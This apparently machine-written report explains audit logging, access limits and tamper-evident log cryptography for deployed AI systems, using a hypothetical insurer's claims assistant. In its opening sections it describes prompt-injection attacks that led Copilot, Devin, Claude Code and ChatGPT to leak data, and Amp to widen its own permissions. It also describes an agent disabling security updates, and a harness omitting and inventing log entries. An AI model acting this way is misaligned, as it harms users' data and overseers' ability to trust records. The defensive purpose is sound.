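# Tamper-evident logs and least-privilege access for deployed AI systems

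## The parts of a deployed AI system and the threats to them

An audit log records, in time order, actions in a computer system and who or what took them, so that others can check them later. Organisations that run language models and other machine-learning systems use such logs to find out who used a model, what its inputs and outputs were, and whether anyone has altered the model or the logs. Logging works alongside access limits, which determine what each person or program can do, and confidentiality measures, chiefly encryption, which determine who can read the data. Logging is also becoming a legal duty for some uses. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow the automatic recording of events. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives the starting dates as 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses that the Act lists and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated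 products.

A hypothetical insurer hosts its own model as a claims assistant, which can read claims and draft payments. Staff have 3,000 accounts and make 200,000 model calls a day, about 2.3 a second on average. Each call leaves a 10-kilobyte record, including 4 kilobytes of model output. The log therefore grows by 2 gigabytes a day, or about 730 gigabytes a year. A year's log fits on one ordinary disk but is far more than anyone could read.

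### One request, from the user to the log

Suppose a claims handler asks the assistant to check whether a burst-pipe claim is payable and, if it is, to draft the payment. The handler logs in with a credential, which is a password, key or token that proves identity to a system and carries permissions. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines authenticating as verifying a claimed identity and authorising as granting access. A token usually does both, so anyone who copies the handler's token can ask for anything the handler can.

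The request then reaches the gateway, the program that all calls to the model pass through. The gateway checks the credential and forwards the text. An intruder in the gateway can read the prompts from all 3,000 accounts, change a request, or attach it to another person's name.

The harness sits behind the gateway and is the program that assembles the model's input and carries out the actions specified in its output. It puts the system prompt, which contains the insurer's standing instructions, before the handler's question. Someone who reads the system prompt learns the rules for approving claims, and if they can also edit it, they can affect every later answer without altering the model, for instance by adding that invoices under £2,000 need no checking.

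The harness also fetches the claim file, with the policy and the plumber's invoice. An attacker needs no access to the insurer's computers at this point, because outsiders write some of these documents. A language model receives both instructions and data as text, so a sentence hidden in an invoice can act as a command. Security researchers call this prompt injection. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes eleven attacks on real AI products and tools, most of which begin this way. In one, an attacker sent a message with a hidden prompt to a user of Microsoft 365 Copilot. When the user asked for a summary, the prompt made Copilot search for private emails, encode what it found and put the result inside a harmless-looking link. Clicking the link sent the data to the attacker.

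The assembled text goes to the model server, which holds the model weights (the learned numbers that make up the model). An attacker can copy the weights and run the model elsewhere, outside the insurer's controls, or alter them to change the assistant's behaviour while leaving the system prompt unchanged.

If the claim is payable, the model's reply contains a tool call, which is a structured request that the harness passes to another program, in this case the payment system. A model that acts in steps by calling tools is an agent, and the damage an intruder can do through it depends on what the tools permit. The coding agent Devin had a tool for opening network ports during tests. Christodorescu and colleagues recount how a malicious web page induced Devin to start a web server over its entire file system and use the tool to put that server on the public internet. Claude Code, another coding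 agent, required human approval for many commands that could send data out, but its developers had exempted the network command "ping". A prompt hidden in a code file got Claude Code to use ping to send out secret keys inside a domain-name lookup.

The system then shows the answer on the handler's screen, and this step can leak data. In the ChatGPT app for macOS, an injected instruction was saved in the app's long-term memory. From then on, it made the app send the user's conversations to an outside server by loading an invisible image whose web address contained the text.

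The last part is the log, which gathers prompts, claim details and answers in one place, so a thief who can read it may not need to break in anywhere else. An intruder who can write to it can remove the traces of what happened in the earlier parts of the system. Investigators depend on that evidence, as they did after the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), most agents write to a simple log file that a malicious tool or add-on can overwrite, whereas operating systems have long had ways to make a log append-only.

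### Five threats

The familiar threat is an outsider with a stolen credential. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with five other cyber agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, warns that attackers can steal agents' keys when organisations leave them unchanged, share them between agents or protect them poorly. The attacker's calls then look like ordinary work. The log records each call accurately but under the victim's name, and detectors tuned to normal behaviour may miss it.

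A customer can misuse legitimate access without stealing anything. The customer may be a client who pays a company for access to a model or, at the insurer, anyone with one of the 3,000 accounts. A claims handler might look up a neighbour's injury claim, or ask the assistant thousands of questions to train a copy on its answers. Each call, considered alone, may be one the system should allow. The handler might also use the assistant to reach things their own account can't, which engineers call the confused deputy problem.

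An insider works for the operator and may be able to open the logs, edit the system prompt or copy the weights. An insider without those rights can sometimes do harm through an agent that has broader permissions. In a hypothetical case from the Australian Signals Directorate, an organisation gives a patch-installing agent write access across the file system. A malicious employee outside the privileged IT group asks the agent to apply a security patch and clean up the firewall logs, and it does both because its permissions allow it.

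An agent can exceed its task without anyone intending harm. The same guidance describes a hypothetical agent that disables security updates to avoid restarts because its goal is to maximise uptime. Prompt injection can also make an agent exceed its task. Sourcegraph's coding agent, Amp, could edit its own settings file, and researchers used a prompt injection to make it widen its own permissions by adding commands to the list it could run without approval.

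The fifth threat is the insurer itself. Suppose a regulator asks whether a person approved every payment that the assistant drafted in March, and the insurer discovers several that nobody approved. Because the insurer owns the servers, holds the keys and employs the administrators, it can delete the records that show this, or avoid creating such records in the first place.

The three controls bear on these threats very unequally.

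| Threat | Logging | Access limits | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider with a stolen credential | Records the calls, but under the victim's name | Cap what the credential opens | Keeps stored records unreadable without a separate key |
| Customer who misuses legitimate access | Main control: the pattern of calls gives the misuse away | Narrow the claims each account can open | Little effect: the customer may read the answers |
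| Insider | Works if the insider cannot edit the log | Split sensitive actions between two people | Keeps administrators from reading prompts |
| Agent that exceeds its task | Shows the excess afterwards, if the agent cannot write to the log | Main control: block the action beforehand | Reduces what the agent can leak |
| Operator that edits its own records | Works only with evidence outside the operator's control | No effect: the operator sets the limits | No effect: the operator holds the keys |

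The controls can also conflict. A log that keeps full prompts gives investigators more evidence, but it exposes more data if someone steals the log.

### Least privilege and separation of duties

Least privilege is one of the two rules behind most access limits, both of which date from the 1970s. Under this rule, every program and every user should operate with the smallest set of privileges that the job requires. In 1974 Saltzer listed five design principles reflected in the security of Multics, an early multi-user computer system. His paper with Schroeder a year later expanded the list to eight, including least privilege, as Smith (2012) recounts in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*. Saltzer and Schroeder argued that least privilege limits the damage from an accident or error and leaves investigators fewer programs to audit when someone misuses a privilege.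 If only the assistant and six payment clerks can draft payments, investigators of a fraudulent draft have seven places to look instead of 3,000.

Separation of duties comes from another of the eight principles, which the 1975 paper called separation of privilege. A two-key lock is more robust than a one-key lock because different people can hold the keys, so no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open it. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives a modern example from payroll, where the person who authorises a paycheck should not also be able to prepare it. At the insurer, the assistant may draft a payment, but somebody else must release it. NIST's catalogue of security controls also applies the rule to logs. Staff who administer access should not also administer audit functions, according to the text reproduced on the Center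 for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5* page. An administrator with both jobs could open a celebrity's claim file and then delete the record of that access.

Another principle, complete mediation, requires a system to check every access every time. Smith judged it sensible but obsolete in 2012, because no single device in a modern network has enough information to decide, but agents have made it relevant again. The Australian Signals Directorate describes systems that check permissions only at start-up, which lets an attacker exploit an approval that is no longer valid. Least privilege has become harder to apply. A conventional app has a fixed purpose, so its developer can list the permissions it needs in advance, whereas an agent's purpose comes from the user's instructions and may change with the next one. Christodorescu and colleagues identify a breach of least privilege in six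 of their eleven cases.

### Hashes, MACs and digital signatures

Access limits reduce the number of people who can alter a record. Log designers use a few cryptographic tools to detect alterations that still happen.

A hash is a short, fixed-length fingerprint of data. The widely used SHA-256 turns any input, from a one-line prompt to a 10-kilobyte record, into 256 bits. Changing a single bit of the input yields a "completely different" result, according to a definition that NIST lists. To check a record, an auditor computes its hash again and compares it with the stored one. But computing a hash requires no secret, so an intruder who changes a payment from £400 to £4,000 can compute the new hash as easily as the insurer did and overwrite the old one.

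A message authentication code, or MAC, adds a secret key. The writer computes a tag t = MAC(k, m) from the key k and the message m, and a checker who holds k repeats the calculation to see whether the tags match. An intruder without k can change m but cannot produce the matching tag. NIST's glossary entry *message authentication code (MAC)* specifies a symmetric key, meaning that the writer and checker use the same one, so anyone who can check a tag can also forge one. TechTarget's *What is a message authentication code (MAC)?* explains that a MAC therefore cannot prove who created a message. This hardly matters while the insurer checks its own log, but it matters a good deal when a regulator does, because the regulator needs the key to check the log and could use the same key to forge entries.

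A digital signature avoids this difficulty by using a pair of keys. The writer signs with a private key, and anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key. The insurer can give the public key to all its auditors because it cannot be used to produce signatures. However, a valid signature shows only that someone with the private key signed those exact bytes, so the insurer can still sign a false record if it holds that key.

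### Tamper-evident, unaltered and complete

A log is tamper-evident if a checker can detect a later change to it. A tamper-proof log is one that nobody can change, and Zhao lists that property among the things no evidence can establish. *AuditWeave* (2026), a design for logging AI-assisted work, states that it "does not prevent tampering; it makes tampering evident".

Saltzer and Schroeder discussed tamper evidence under the name "compromise recording" and compared it to a strong padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet. A burglar can get in easily but leaves damage that the next user will see. They doubted that this would work on computers, where a clever attacker can undo the damage, including any record of the tampering. Hash chains partly address this objection. Each record includes the hash of the one before it, so changing one record breaks the link to the next. However, *AuditWeave* on its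 own does not protect against someone who controls the storage and recomputes the whole chain. Few agent systems have even this limited protection. *Auditable Agents* (2026) found tamper-evident or cryptographically protected records in only two of the approaches it surveyed.

Even a log that nobody has altered may be incomplete. A log is complete if it records every event it should. Financial auditors test for completeness separately from occurrence, which means that the recorded events really happened. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), another tamper-evident log for agents, lists completeness as a non-goal.

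Zhao proves that sealing a log cannot show whether entries were left out. For example, the insurer's log for March could be identical in two cases. In the first, the assistant drafts payments A and B, and a person approves each. In the second, it also drafts payment C, which nobody approves, and the insurer leaves C out of the log. Any rule that uses only the log must give the same verdict in both cases, but the claim that a person approved every payment is true only in the first. The only verdict that is never wrong is therefore that the log is not enough to decide. Signatures and hash chains do not help, because they cover only the entries that the insurer chose to write.

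Zhao's proof assumes an operator who omits events but never invents them. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested both omission and invention in *Hearsay*. They gave a coding agent's harness a hash chain over its own record and made it falsify the record as it ran. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it inserted a sentence the model had never produced. The chain verified in all 28 runs. Careful reading did not reveal the omissions either. A language model that examined the records judged 7 of the 14 with a missing reply to be unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 honest ones.

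Omissions also occur when nobody intends to deceive. SWE-agent, a widely used harness for coding agents, accepts one tool call per turn. When a model sends several at once, the harness rejects the reply, prompts the model for a single call, and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. Dai and colleagues ran SWE-agent as released and found tool calls missing from the records of 19 of 28 runs with one vendor's model. Each record looked complete, and the researchers found the gaps only because they had kept a second log outside the harness.

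## Choosing what to record and where to record it

Suppose a customer complains in August about a £400 payment that an insurer's AI assistant drafted in March. An investigator needs to know who asked for the draft, which documents the model received and which payment rules applied that day. A log of only questions and answers lacks this information, however well the insurer protects it against alteration. The insurer has to decide in advance what each record will contain and which program will write it.

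### The fields of a record

The request about the burst pipe might leave the record below, in which all the values are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Record and request | Record 48210377, part of request R-7731 |
| Time | 12 March 2026, 10:42:07.318 UTC |
| Person | Claims handler H-2204 |
| Agent | Claims assistant, instance 6 |
| Authority relied on | Handler's right to work on claim C-58113; assistant's right to draft payments up to £5,000 |
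| Model version | Claims model 4.2, with the hash of its weights |
| System-prompt version | Version 31, with its hash |
| Input | "Is claim C-58113 payable? If so, draft the payment." |
| Retrieved sources | Claim file (version 7), policy wording (version 3), plumber's invoice (version 1), with a hash of each |
| Tool call and arguments | Draft payment: claim C-58113, payee the policyholder, amount £400 |
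| Output | "The policy covers this damage. I have drafted a payment of £400 for release." |
| Policy decision | Draft allowed under rule 12; release held for a payment clerk |

The record names the person and the agent separately so that an investigator can see that the assistant filled in the payment and which of the 3,000 account holders asked for it. The authority field lists the permissions the system relied on when it allowed the action. If the assistant had the right to open this claim but the handler did not, the field would list only the assistant's permission, and an investigator would recognise the confused deputy problem.

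The log should record each tool call's exact arguments because the reply on the handler's screen is separate text. The reply may mention £400 while the call specifies £4,000, and the payment system acts on the call. The log should also record policy decisions, including refusals. A refused draft never reaches the payment system, so five refused attempts to pay the same unknown account might leave no trace anywhere else.

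Documents are harder to fit in the record. If a 10-kilobyte record includes 4 kilobytes of output, the rest has room for about 1,000 words of English, and the policy wording alone is probably longer than that. The record therefore gives each document's version and hash. An investigator can use the hash to confirm that an archived file is the one the model received, but not to recover a missing file. If the plumber's invoice contained a hidden instruction, the invoice is the main evidence. The insurer should therefore keep every document version the assistant has read for as long as it keeps the log. It should keep system prompts for the same period, and can store each version once.

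### Records of changes and approvals

The sample record shows that system prompt 31 was in use, but not who wrote it or whether anyone approved it. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a log that also covers this history. The log runs from the choice of a base model through training, testing and release to incidents in use, with human decisions and technical events in the same sequence.

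They illustrate the need with a hypothetical bank whose chatbot recommends a mortgage that the bank's underwriters later find unsuitable for the customer. Months afterwards, the bank has to work out which model version, prompt template and settings were in use, and who had approved them. They write that in many organisations this information is scattered across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads.

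In their design, small programs called emitters sit inside the software for training, deployment and serving, and each writes an event when something changes. People add their own entries through a command-line tool. An entry can be an approval, a waiver of a standard control, or a formal statement, for instance that a dataset's licence permits its use. Each one names the person responsible, the reason and the systems it applies to. All events share a short list of fields:

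- an event number, the time and the type of event
- the system and the actor
- the model, dataset and deployment concerned
- free-form details
- hashes that link the event to the one before, with an optional signature

The shared identifiers make the trail searchable. An investigator at the insurer could pull every event for the claims assistant in March and see that prompt 31 went live on the 2nd, after a manager approved it on 27 February. A program could also enforce this order of approval before deployment. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that stricter versions of the format, which they call profiles, might require an approval before any deployment event.

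The shared list has no field for retrieved documents, tool calls or the authority behind an action. These go into the free-form details, where two teams may well record them differently. An organisation that runs agents would need its own profile to make recording them compulsory.

Ojewale and colleagues also built a small open-source library to show that the design fits existing software. For each call to a model, it logs the web path, the response time, hashes of the request and the answer and, optionally, a short preview of the text. They prefer such metadata to raw text for privacy, and would keep fuller logs elsewhere under tighter access. The hashes alone would be almost useless for the August complaint, because an investigator can only use them to check a copy of the text that somebody else has kept. Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge that a trail gives the order of events without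 showing that one caused another. They leave to later studies the questions of how auditors use such trails and whether having one changes anybody's behaviour.

Common monitoring tools have also tended to leave out the text of prompts and outputs. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets shared formats for monitoring data, publishes conventions for generative AI. In 2025 these treated prompts and outputs as optional content that a developer had to switch on. Amazon's Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI, two cloud services for running models, likewise saved full prompts and answers only if the customer enabled this. These defaults change between versions, but an operator can check its own set-up in a few minutes by sending a prompt that contains an unusual phrase and searching the log for it.

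### Capture points

A capture point is the place in the system where a program makes a record. The insurer has at least five to choose from.

| Capture point | Can record | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | The handler's login, the question, the final answer | Documents fetched and tools called behind it; calls that go round it |
| Harness | The assembled input, the documents, the tool calls | Whatever it discards or misreports |
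| Model server | The exact text that went into and came out of the model; the model version | The handler, if all calls arrive under one shared credential; whether anyone carried out a tool call |
| Claims database | Which claims it released, to which credential, and when | The reason for the read; reads of copies held elsewhere |
| Payment system | Each draft and release, with the amount | The prompt and documents that led to it |

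No single capture point can fill in the whole sample record. The harness comes closest, but it is unreliable as the only source because it can omit or invent entries while its hash chain still verifies, as Dai and colleagues showed. Asking the model to list what it has read is even less reliable, because the list is also generated text and may be wrong by accident or because the invoice contained an instruction to leave something out.

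The claims database is better placed to record reads because it must handle every request before releasing a claim. The program that performs the read can write the record in the same step, whatever the model, the harness or the handler does. An injected instruction can change what the assistant requests, but it cannot stop the database from recording the request unless the assistant also has rights over the database's log. The same is true of the payment system. In Zhao's example, where the insurer leaves a payment out of the assistant's log, the payment system would still have its own entry for the draft.

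A database record is also limited if the assistant connects under one shared account, because it will attribute all 200,000 reads a day to "claims assistant" and name no handler. The gateway should give each request a number, and the harness should pass that number to every system it calls, along with a credential that identifies both the handler and the assistant. Matching records by time is much less reliable, because at 2.3 calls a second, two clocks that differ by five seconds leave about a dozen candidates for each read, and more at busy times.

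Many assistants search an index built from documents instead of opening the documents themselves, and some keep recent results in a temporary store. Reads of these copies never reach the original database, so whichever system holds a copy has to log them. The insurer therefore needs a list of every place the assistant can get claim data from.

### The gap in Microsoft 365 Copilot's audit log

Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, had a gap of this sort in 2025. Zack Korman, a security researcher at the training company Pistachio, found it on 4 July while testing a feature that used the audit log. He writes in Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You* that when an employee asks Copilot to summarise a file, the log normally records that Copilot read the file on the employee's behalf. Sometimes, however, Copilot returned the summary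 but the log had no entry for the file.

The gap could affect any file, including ones the employee had never opened through Copilot. An employee could cause it deliberately, for example when collecting documents before leaving for a competitor. It also happened by chance, which is how Korman noticed it. Organisations that must account for every access to personal data, such as those covered by the US health-privacy law HIPAA, could therefore have had incomplete logs without anyone intending it.

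Korman reported the problem to Microsoft at once. By 10 July Copilot's behaviour had changed, although Microsoft's tracking page still listed the report as one its staff were trying to reproduce. On 2 August Microsoft told Korman that it would release a full fix on 17 August and that Korman could publish from the 18th. It rated the flaw "important", one level below "critical", and declined to issue a CVE, the public identifier that security teams use to track known flaws, saying the fix would reach customers automatically. On a call on 14 August it said it had no plans to tell customers about the flaw.

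Korman later learned that Michael Bargury, chief technology officer of the security company Zenity, had found and disclosed the same problem about a year earlier.

Nearly all of this comes from Korman's post, the only report listed under *Incident 1218* in the AI Incident Database, and Microsoft's side appears only as Korman relays it. The fix and the severity rating suggest that the flaw was real, but nobody has published how often it occurred by chance. Korman's objection to Microsoft not notifying customers holds at almost any frequency, because the automatic fix corrects the log only from August 2025 onwards. If a customer's log for June 2025 doesn't show an employee reading a file through Copilot, the employee may still have read it, and without a notice the customer has no reason to doubt the log.

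Microsoft designed its log to record a read through Copilot as a Copilot interaction, not as a file access by the employee. Pistachio defends this in its post because the employee never opened the file directly. The argument is sound, but the design leaves Copilot's entry as the only trace of the read in the log. The file store could write a second entry that names Copilot as the reader and the employee as the person it acted for. That would describe the event correctly, and if the Copilot entry were missing, the file store's entry would have no match. If Copilot answered from an index, the index would have to write the second entry instead.

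### What EU law and the draft standards require

The EU's AI Act leaves most of these design choices open. *Article 12*, on the European Commission's website, requires a high-risk system's logs to cover its whole lifetime and to capture events relevant to identifying when the system may present a risk or has been substantially modified, to the provider's monitoring after release, and to monitoring by the organisation that uses the system. The article lists specific contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. Those systems must log the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

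Article 19, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to keep the logs they control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data-protection law, provides otherwise. The sixth paragraph of the European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same requirement for deployers, the organisations that use a system. Financial institutions subject to EU rules on internal governance keep the logs as part of the documentation those rules already require.

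The insurer built its assistant and also uses it, so under the Act it would be both provider and deployer. It is less certain that the assistant counts as high-risk. The National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* includes pricing for life and health insurance among the listed uses, and a tool that checks burst-pipe claims doesn't obviously belong on that list. Using the assistant to price health insurance would make it high-risk.

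Six months is still a sensible planning figure. At 2 gigabytes a day, 183 days of records take up 366 gigabytes, and three copies about 1.1 terabytes. If the insurer put 200 kilobytes of source documents into every record instead of referring to them, the log would grow by 42 gigabytes a day and reach about 7.7 terabytes per copy over the same period. A company of this size could afford even that. The stronger reasons to keep less are the damage a thief could do with the log and the duty to delete personal data.

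These duties do not apply yet. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them from August 2026 and August 2027 to December 2027 and August 2028. One reason was that the technical standards were late, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026. The European standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025.

A company that follows a harmonised standard, one that the EU has formally listed under the Act, is presumed to comply with the matching legal duty. By October 2026 the EU had published only one, on quality management. Two drafts cover logging. Adam Leon Smith (2026) explains in *Two standards, one architecture* that ISO/IEC 24970 supplies the international technical specification, while the European draft prEN 18229-1 ties it to the Act. In June 2026 ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final-draft stage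 and prEN 18229-1 was out for comment. Neither seems to have been published by early December 2026, and a standards catalogue lists mid-2027 dates for the European versions of both.

None of the three articles mentions hashes, signatures or any other protection against alteration. Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* (2026) argues that a log has no value as evidence if someone can alter it without detection, and that signing each action with a key the agent does not hold would satisfy the aim of Article 12. Its author is building a product that does this. The case for signing is reasonable, but the Act doesn't require it, and valid signatures on every recorded entry would not have revealed the missing Copilot entries.

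The international draft goes a little further than the Act. The version of *Artificial intelligence* (2025) that ISO/IEC put out to a vote requires ("shall") an organisation to identify its requirements for integrity and confidentiality, protect the information, and design its logging to represent events accurately. It recommends ("should") that entries keep their integrity over time. It lists checking that log data is accurate, complete and free of tampering as a possible part of logging ("can"). The general clauses therefore oblige the insurer to protect its logs but let it choose the mechanism.

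The draft also requires different information from that in the sample record. *EU AI Act* (2025), by the German engineering association VDE, summarises the clause on required information, most of which concerns faults: error codes, severity, failed operations, retries and recovery steps. The clause also covers timestamps, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user identities. This information would be more useful for finding out why the assistant crashed than for finding out whether it had permission to draft a payment. The summary also describes rules on who may read, write or delete logs.

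The European draft, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, sets a more demanding aim. It defines traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct enough of how a system functioned from its automatic logs for an authority or provider to verify that the system stayed within its intended purpose. Its definition of an event includes an expected change that doesn't occur, such as a missing approval before a payment. Where harm would be irreversible, logs must be kept until someone can identify the harm and trace its source, which could take much longer than six months. The draft also has a clause on log protection and defines integrity as "accuracy and completeness". To meet this definition, a company would have to test for missing records as well as altered ones.

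### Testing for missing records

The insurer can run such a test with the claims database's own log. The tester draws a random sample of the reads recorded there as the assistant's, then uses the request numbers to look for the matching entries in the AI log. The sample should come from the database's log because checking a sample from the AI log against the database would reveal invented entries but not missing ones.

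Suppose the tester checks 300 reads and finds all of them in the AI log. If a share *p* of all reads were missing, the chance of drawing 300 that were all present would be (1 − *p*)^300. Setting this to 0.05 gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or about 0.0099. The tester can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 1% of reads are missing. For a sample of *n* reads with none missing, this upper limit is approximately 3/*n*.

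A 1% limit is loose at this scale. If each of the 200,000 daily calls reads the database once, 2,000 reads a day could be missing from the AI log and the sample of 300 would still have a 5% chance of including none of them. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes a sample of about 3,000 reads. If one of the 300 sampled reads is missing from the log, the limit rises to about 1.6% and, more usefully, the insurer has a specific failure to investigate.

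With shared request numbers, a program can compare all 200,000 reads every night without sampling. Sampling is needed only for checks that require a person, such as whether the AI log names the right claim and handler. Checking 300 samples at two minutes each takes ten hours.

Sampling is also unlikely to catch someone who hides a few chosen entries. If an employee removes ten of a month's 6 million reads from the AI log, a random sample of 300 has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of including one of them. The nightly comparison would find all ten if the database's log is intact. Someone who can edit both logs can remove the same ten entries from each and pass either test, so the insurer should give the two logs different administrators. Because the insurer owns both logs, neither test helps a regulator who suspects the insurer itself, unless an outside witness holds evidence of what the logs contained.

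## Making changes to a log detectable

The nightly comparison between the AI log and the claims database's log works only if nobody has edited the database's log. The usual way to make such edits detectable is to build a chain of hashes and then add secret keys.

### A hash chain over four records

In a hash chain, the logging program stores with each record a hash computed from that record and the previous hash: hᵢ = H(recordᵢ, hᵢ₋₁). H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and h₀ is a fixed starting value, for example 32 zero bytes. Suppose the burst-pipe claim produces four records, and somebody later changes the payment in record 2 from £400 to £4,000.

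| Record | Stored hash | What a checker computes after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Handler H-2204 asks about claim C-58113 | h₁ | h₁ |
| 2. Assistant drafts a payment of £400 (now £4,000) | h₂ | A different value |
| 3. Clerk releases the payment | h₃ | A different value |
| 4. Handler closes the claim | h₄ | A different value |

The first mismatch shows the checker that the problem starts at record 2. If the intruder replaces h₂ with the new value, the mismatch moves to record 3, because the program computed h₃ from the old h₂. Deleting a record from the middle or swapping two records also causes a mismatch.

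An intruder who can write to the whole file can also compute new values for h₂, h₃ and h₄ and overwrite the old ones, leaving a valid chain in which the assistant drafted £4,000. On a computer that hashes a gigabyte a second, redoing a full day's log takes about two seconds. The rewrite changes h₄, the last hash, so it can be detected if a witness outside the insurer's control has kept the old value.

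### A key that changes after every record

A MAC makes the rewrite harder. The logging program stores a tag tᵢ = MAC(k, hᵢ) with each record, and the intruder needs the key k to replace it. But the program needs k for every new record, so it keeps k on the machine that writes the log. An intruder who takes over that machine can use k to rebuild the tags along with the chain.

Forward security deals with this by replacing the key as the log grows. Bellare and Yee, in *Forward-Security in Private-Key Cryptography* (2001, first version 1998), change the key at set intervals. Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, also from the late 1990s, change it after every record. In their scheme, the program shares a first key, A₁, with a verifier on another machine before the log starts. It tags record 1 with A₁, computes A₂ = H(A₁), and overwrites A₁ so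 that no copy remains. It then tags record 2 with A₂, and so on.

Suppose the intruder arrives after record 4, when the only key on the machine is A₅. To change the £400 in record 2 and give the record a valid tag, they need A₂. Getting A₂ from A₅ would mean reversing the hash function, which nobody knows how to do for SHA-256. The verifier has A₁, so it hashes that once to get A₂ and checks record 2's tag.

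The intruder can still forge record 5 and everything after it, because A₅ yields all the later keys. Schneier and Kelsey say that once an attacker controls the machine, the attacker also controls what it writes to the log. Changing keys at intervals rather than after every record exposes slightly more records, because all the records in the current interval share a key. At the insurer's average call rate, changing the key once a minute would let an intruder rewrite up to about 140 records from before the break-in.

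Schneier and Kelsey also encrypt each record with a key computed from Aᵢ and the record's type. The verifier can therefore give an auditor only the decryption keys for payment drafts. The auditor can read those records but cannot compute Aᵢ from the keys, and so cannot forge the records' tags.

In their view, the scheme is worth using only where the logging machine has no fast, reliable link to a trusted machine, because with one it could send each record there immediately. The insurer has such a link, since its log grows by only about 23 kilobytes a second, which any office network can carry. It should send records to a second machine as it writes them and rely on forward security when the link is down.

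As with any MAC, a regulator who holds A₁ can forge the log as well as check it. *Logcrypt* (Holt and Seamons, 2005) avoids this by combining forward security with public-key methods. Some later schemes for making such signatures more compact were broken. *EmLog* (Shepherd, Akram and Markantonakis, 2017) describes how Hartung attacked LogFAS and two versions of FssAgg, recovering secret keys and forging logs. An operator with a modest volume of records has little reason to take that risk when it can sign the latest hash with an ordinary digital signature.

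### Truncation

An intruder who cannot alter old records may still be able to delete the newest ones. In the example, they remove records 3 and 4 together with their tags. Records 1 and 2 still verify, and the log looks as if nothing happened after the draft.

However, the intruder cannot add to the shortened log, because a new third record would need a tag made with A₃, which no longer exists. The log therefore has to stop at the second record. An assistant that handles 2.3 calls a second rarely goes long without a call during working hours, so a gap then could reveal the change, though one at three in the morning might go unnoticed.

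In Schneier and Kelsey's scheme, the program finishes a log file by writing a closing entry, tagging it and destroying the key, so a finished file without a valid closing entry is suspect. For a file that is still open, an auditor can have the program log a new message immediately before the check. If the log had ended at record 2, that message would carry a tag made with A₃.

*Faster Yet Safer* (Hoang, Wu and Yuan, 2022) presents QuickLog2, a system that needs neither step. It keeps one running tag for the whole log instead of a tag for each record. It combines the individual tags by XOR, a bit-by-bit operation in which combining the same value twice cancels it out. After four records, the running tag is T = t₁ ⊕ t₂ ⊕ t₃ ⊕ t₄. To remove record 4 undetected, an intruder would have to cancel t₄, but QuickLog2 has erased both t₄ and the key that made it. Each record needs a fresh key because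 an intruder could reorder records that shared a key and leave T unchanged.

However, a failed check shows only that something in the log has changed. Saving a copy of T now and then would help locate the change, but it would also undo the protection. If the value of T after record 2 is saved in the file, the intruder can delete records 3 and 4 and restore the old T, and the log will pass the check.

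### Nitro

In *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging*, Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem by encrypting the saved tags. Their system, Nitro, protects the Linux operating system's log of system calls, which are the requests programs make to open a file, start another program or send data.

Nitro is designed to protect logs from an attacker who breaks into a machine and then gains root access, which means full control of it. By then the log contains the system calls that made up the attack, and the attacker wants to erase them. Most earlier systems were vulnerable at this point because the kernel (the core of the operating system) put each record in a queue and a separate program sealed it later. In 2020 Paccagnella and colleagues showed that an attacker could gain root access and edit the queued records before the program sealed them. According to Hoang and colleagues, the attack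 broke all the Linux logging systems then in use. Paccagnella's team responded with KennyLoggings, which seals each record inside the kernel before it joins the queue, and Nitro does the same. Nitro's designers assume that the attacker cannot read the kernel's secrets before gaining root access, that nobody can recover an overwritten key, and that a trusted machine collects the log from time to time.

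An AI log can have the same weakness. If the insurer's gateway holds records in memory and seals them in batches every five seconds, someone could alter about a dozen records just before each batch is sealed.

Zhao and colleagues define a security property, forward authenticity, as a game. The attacker chooses a series of q records, and the system seals them using secret starting values. The attacker then receives the current key and state, the final tag, and an encrypted tag for every record, which is more than a real intruder would find. The attacker submits a log and a tag, and wins if the log changes or omits any of the first q records and the tag still equals the one the auditor computes. Records added after the first q do not count, because any intruder with the current key can add those.

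An attacker can always win this game against KennyLoggings because it stores its tags unencrypted. The attacker submits only the first few records, with the tag that belongs to the last of them. Requesting a fresh message before an audit would expose the cut, so this weakness is less serious than it sounds. For Nitro's scheme, Zhao and colleagues prove that the attacker must break the underlying keyed function or guess a tag. A guess at a 64-bit tag has about a 1 in 2⁶⁴ chance of succeeding.

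The encryption adds little work. For each record, Nitro computes three values from a secret state: the next state, the next key and a mask. It adds the record's tag to the running tag by XOR, as QuickLog2 does. Before saving a copy of the running tag, it combines that copy with the mask. It then overwrites the old state. An intruder who finds the saved copy cannot remove the mask, because the state that produced it is gone. The auditor can compute every mask from the starting values, which the auditor kept.

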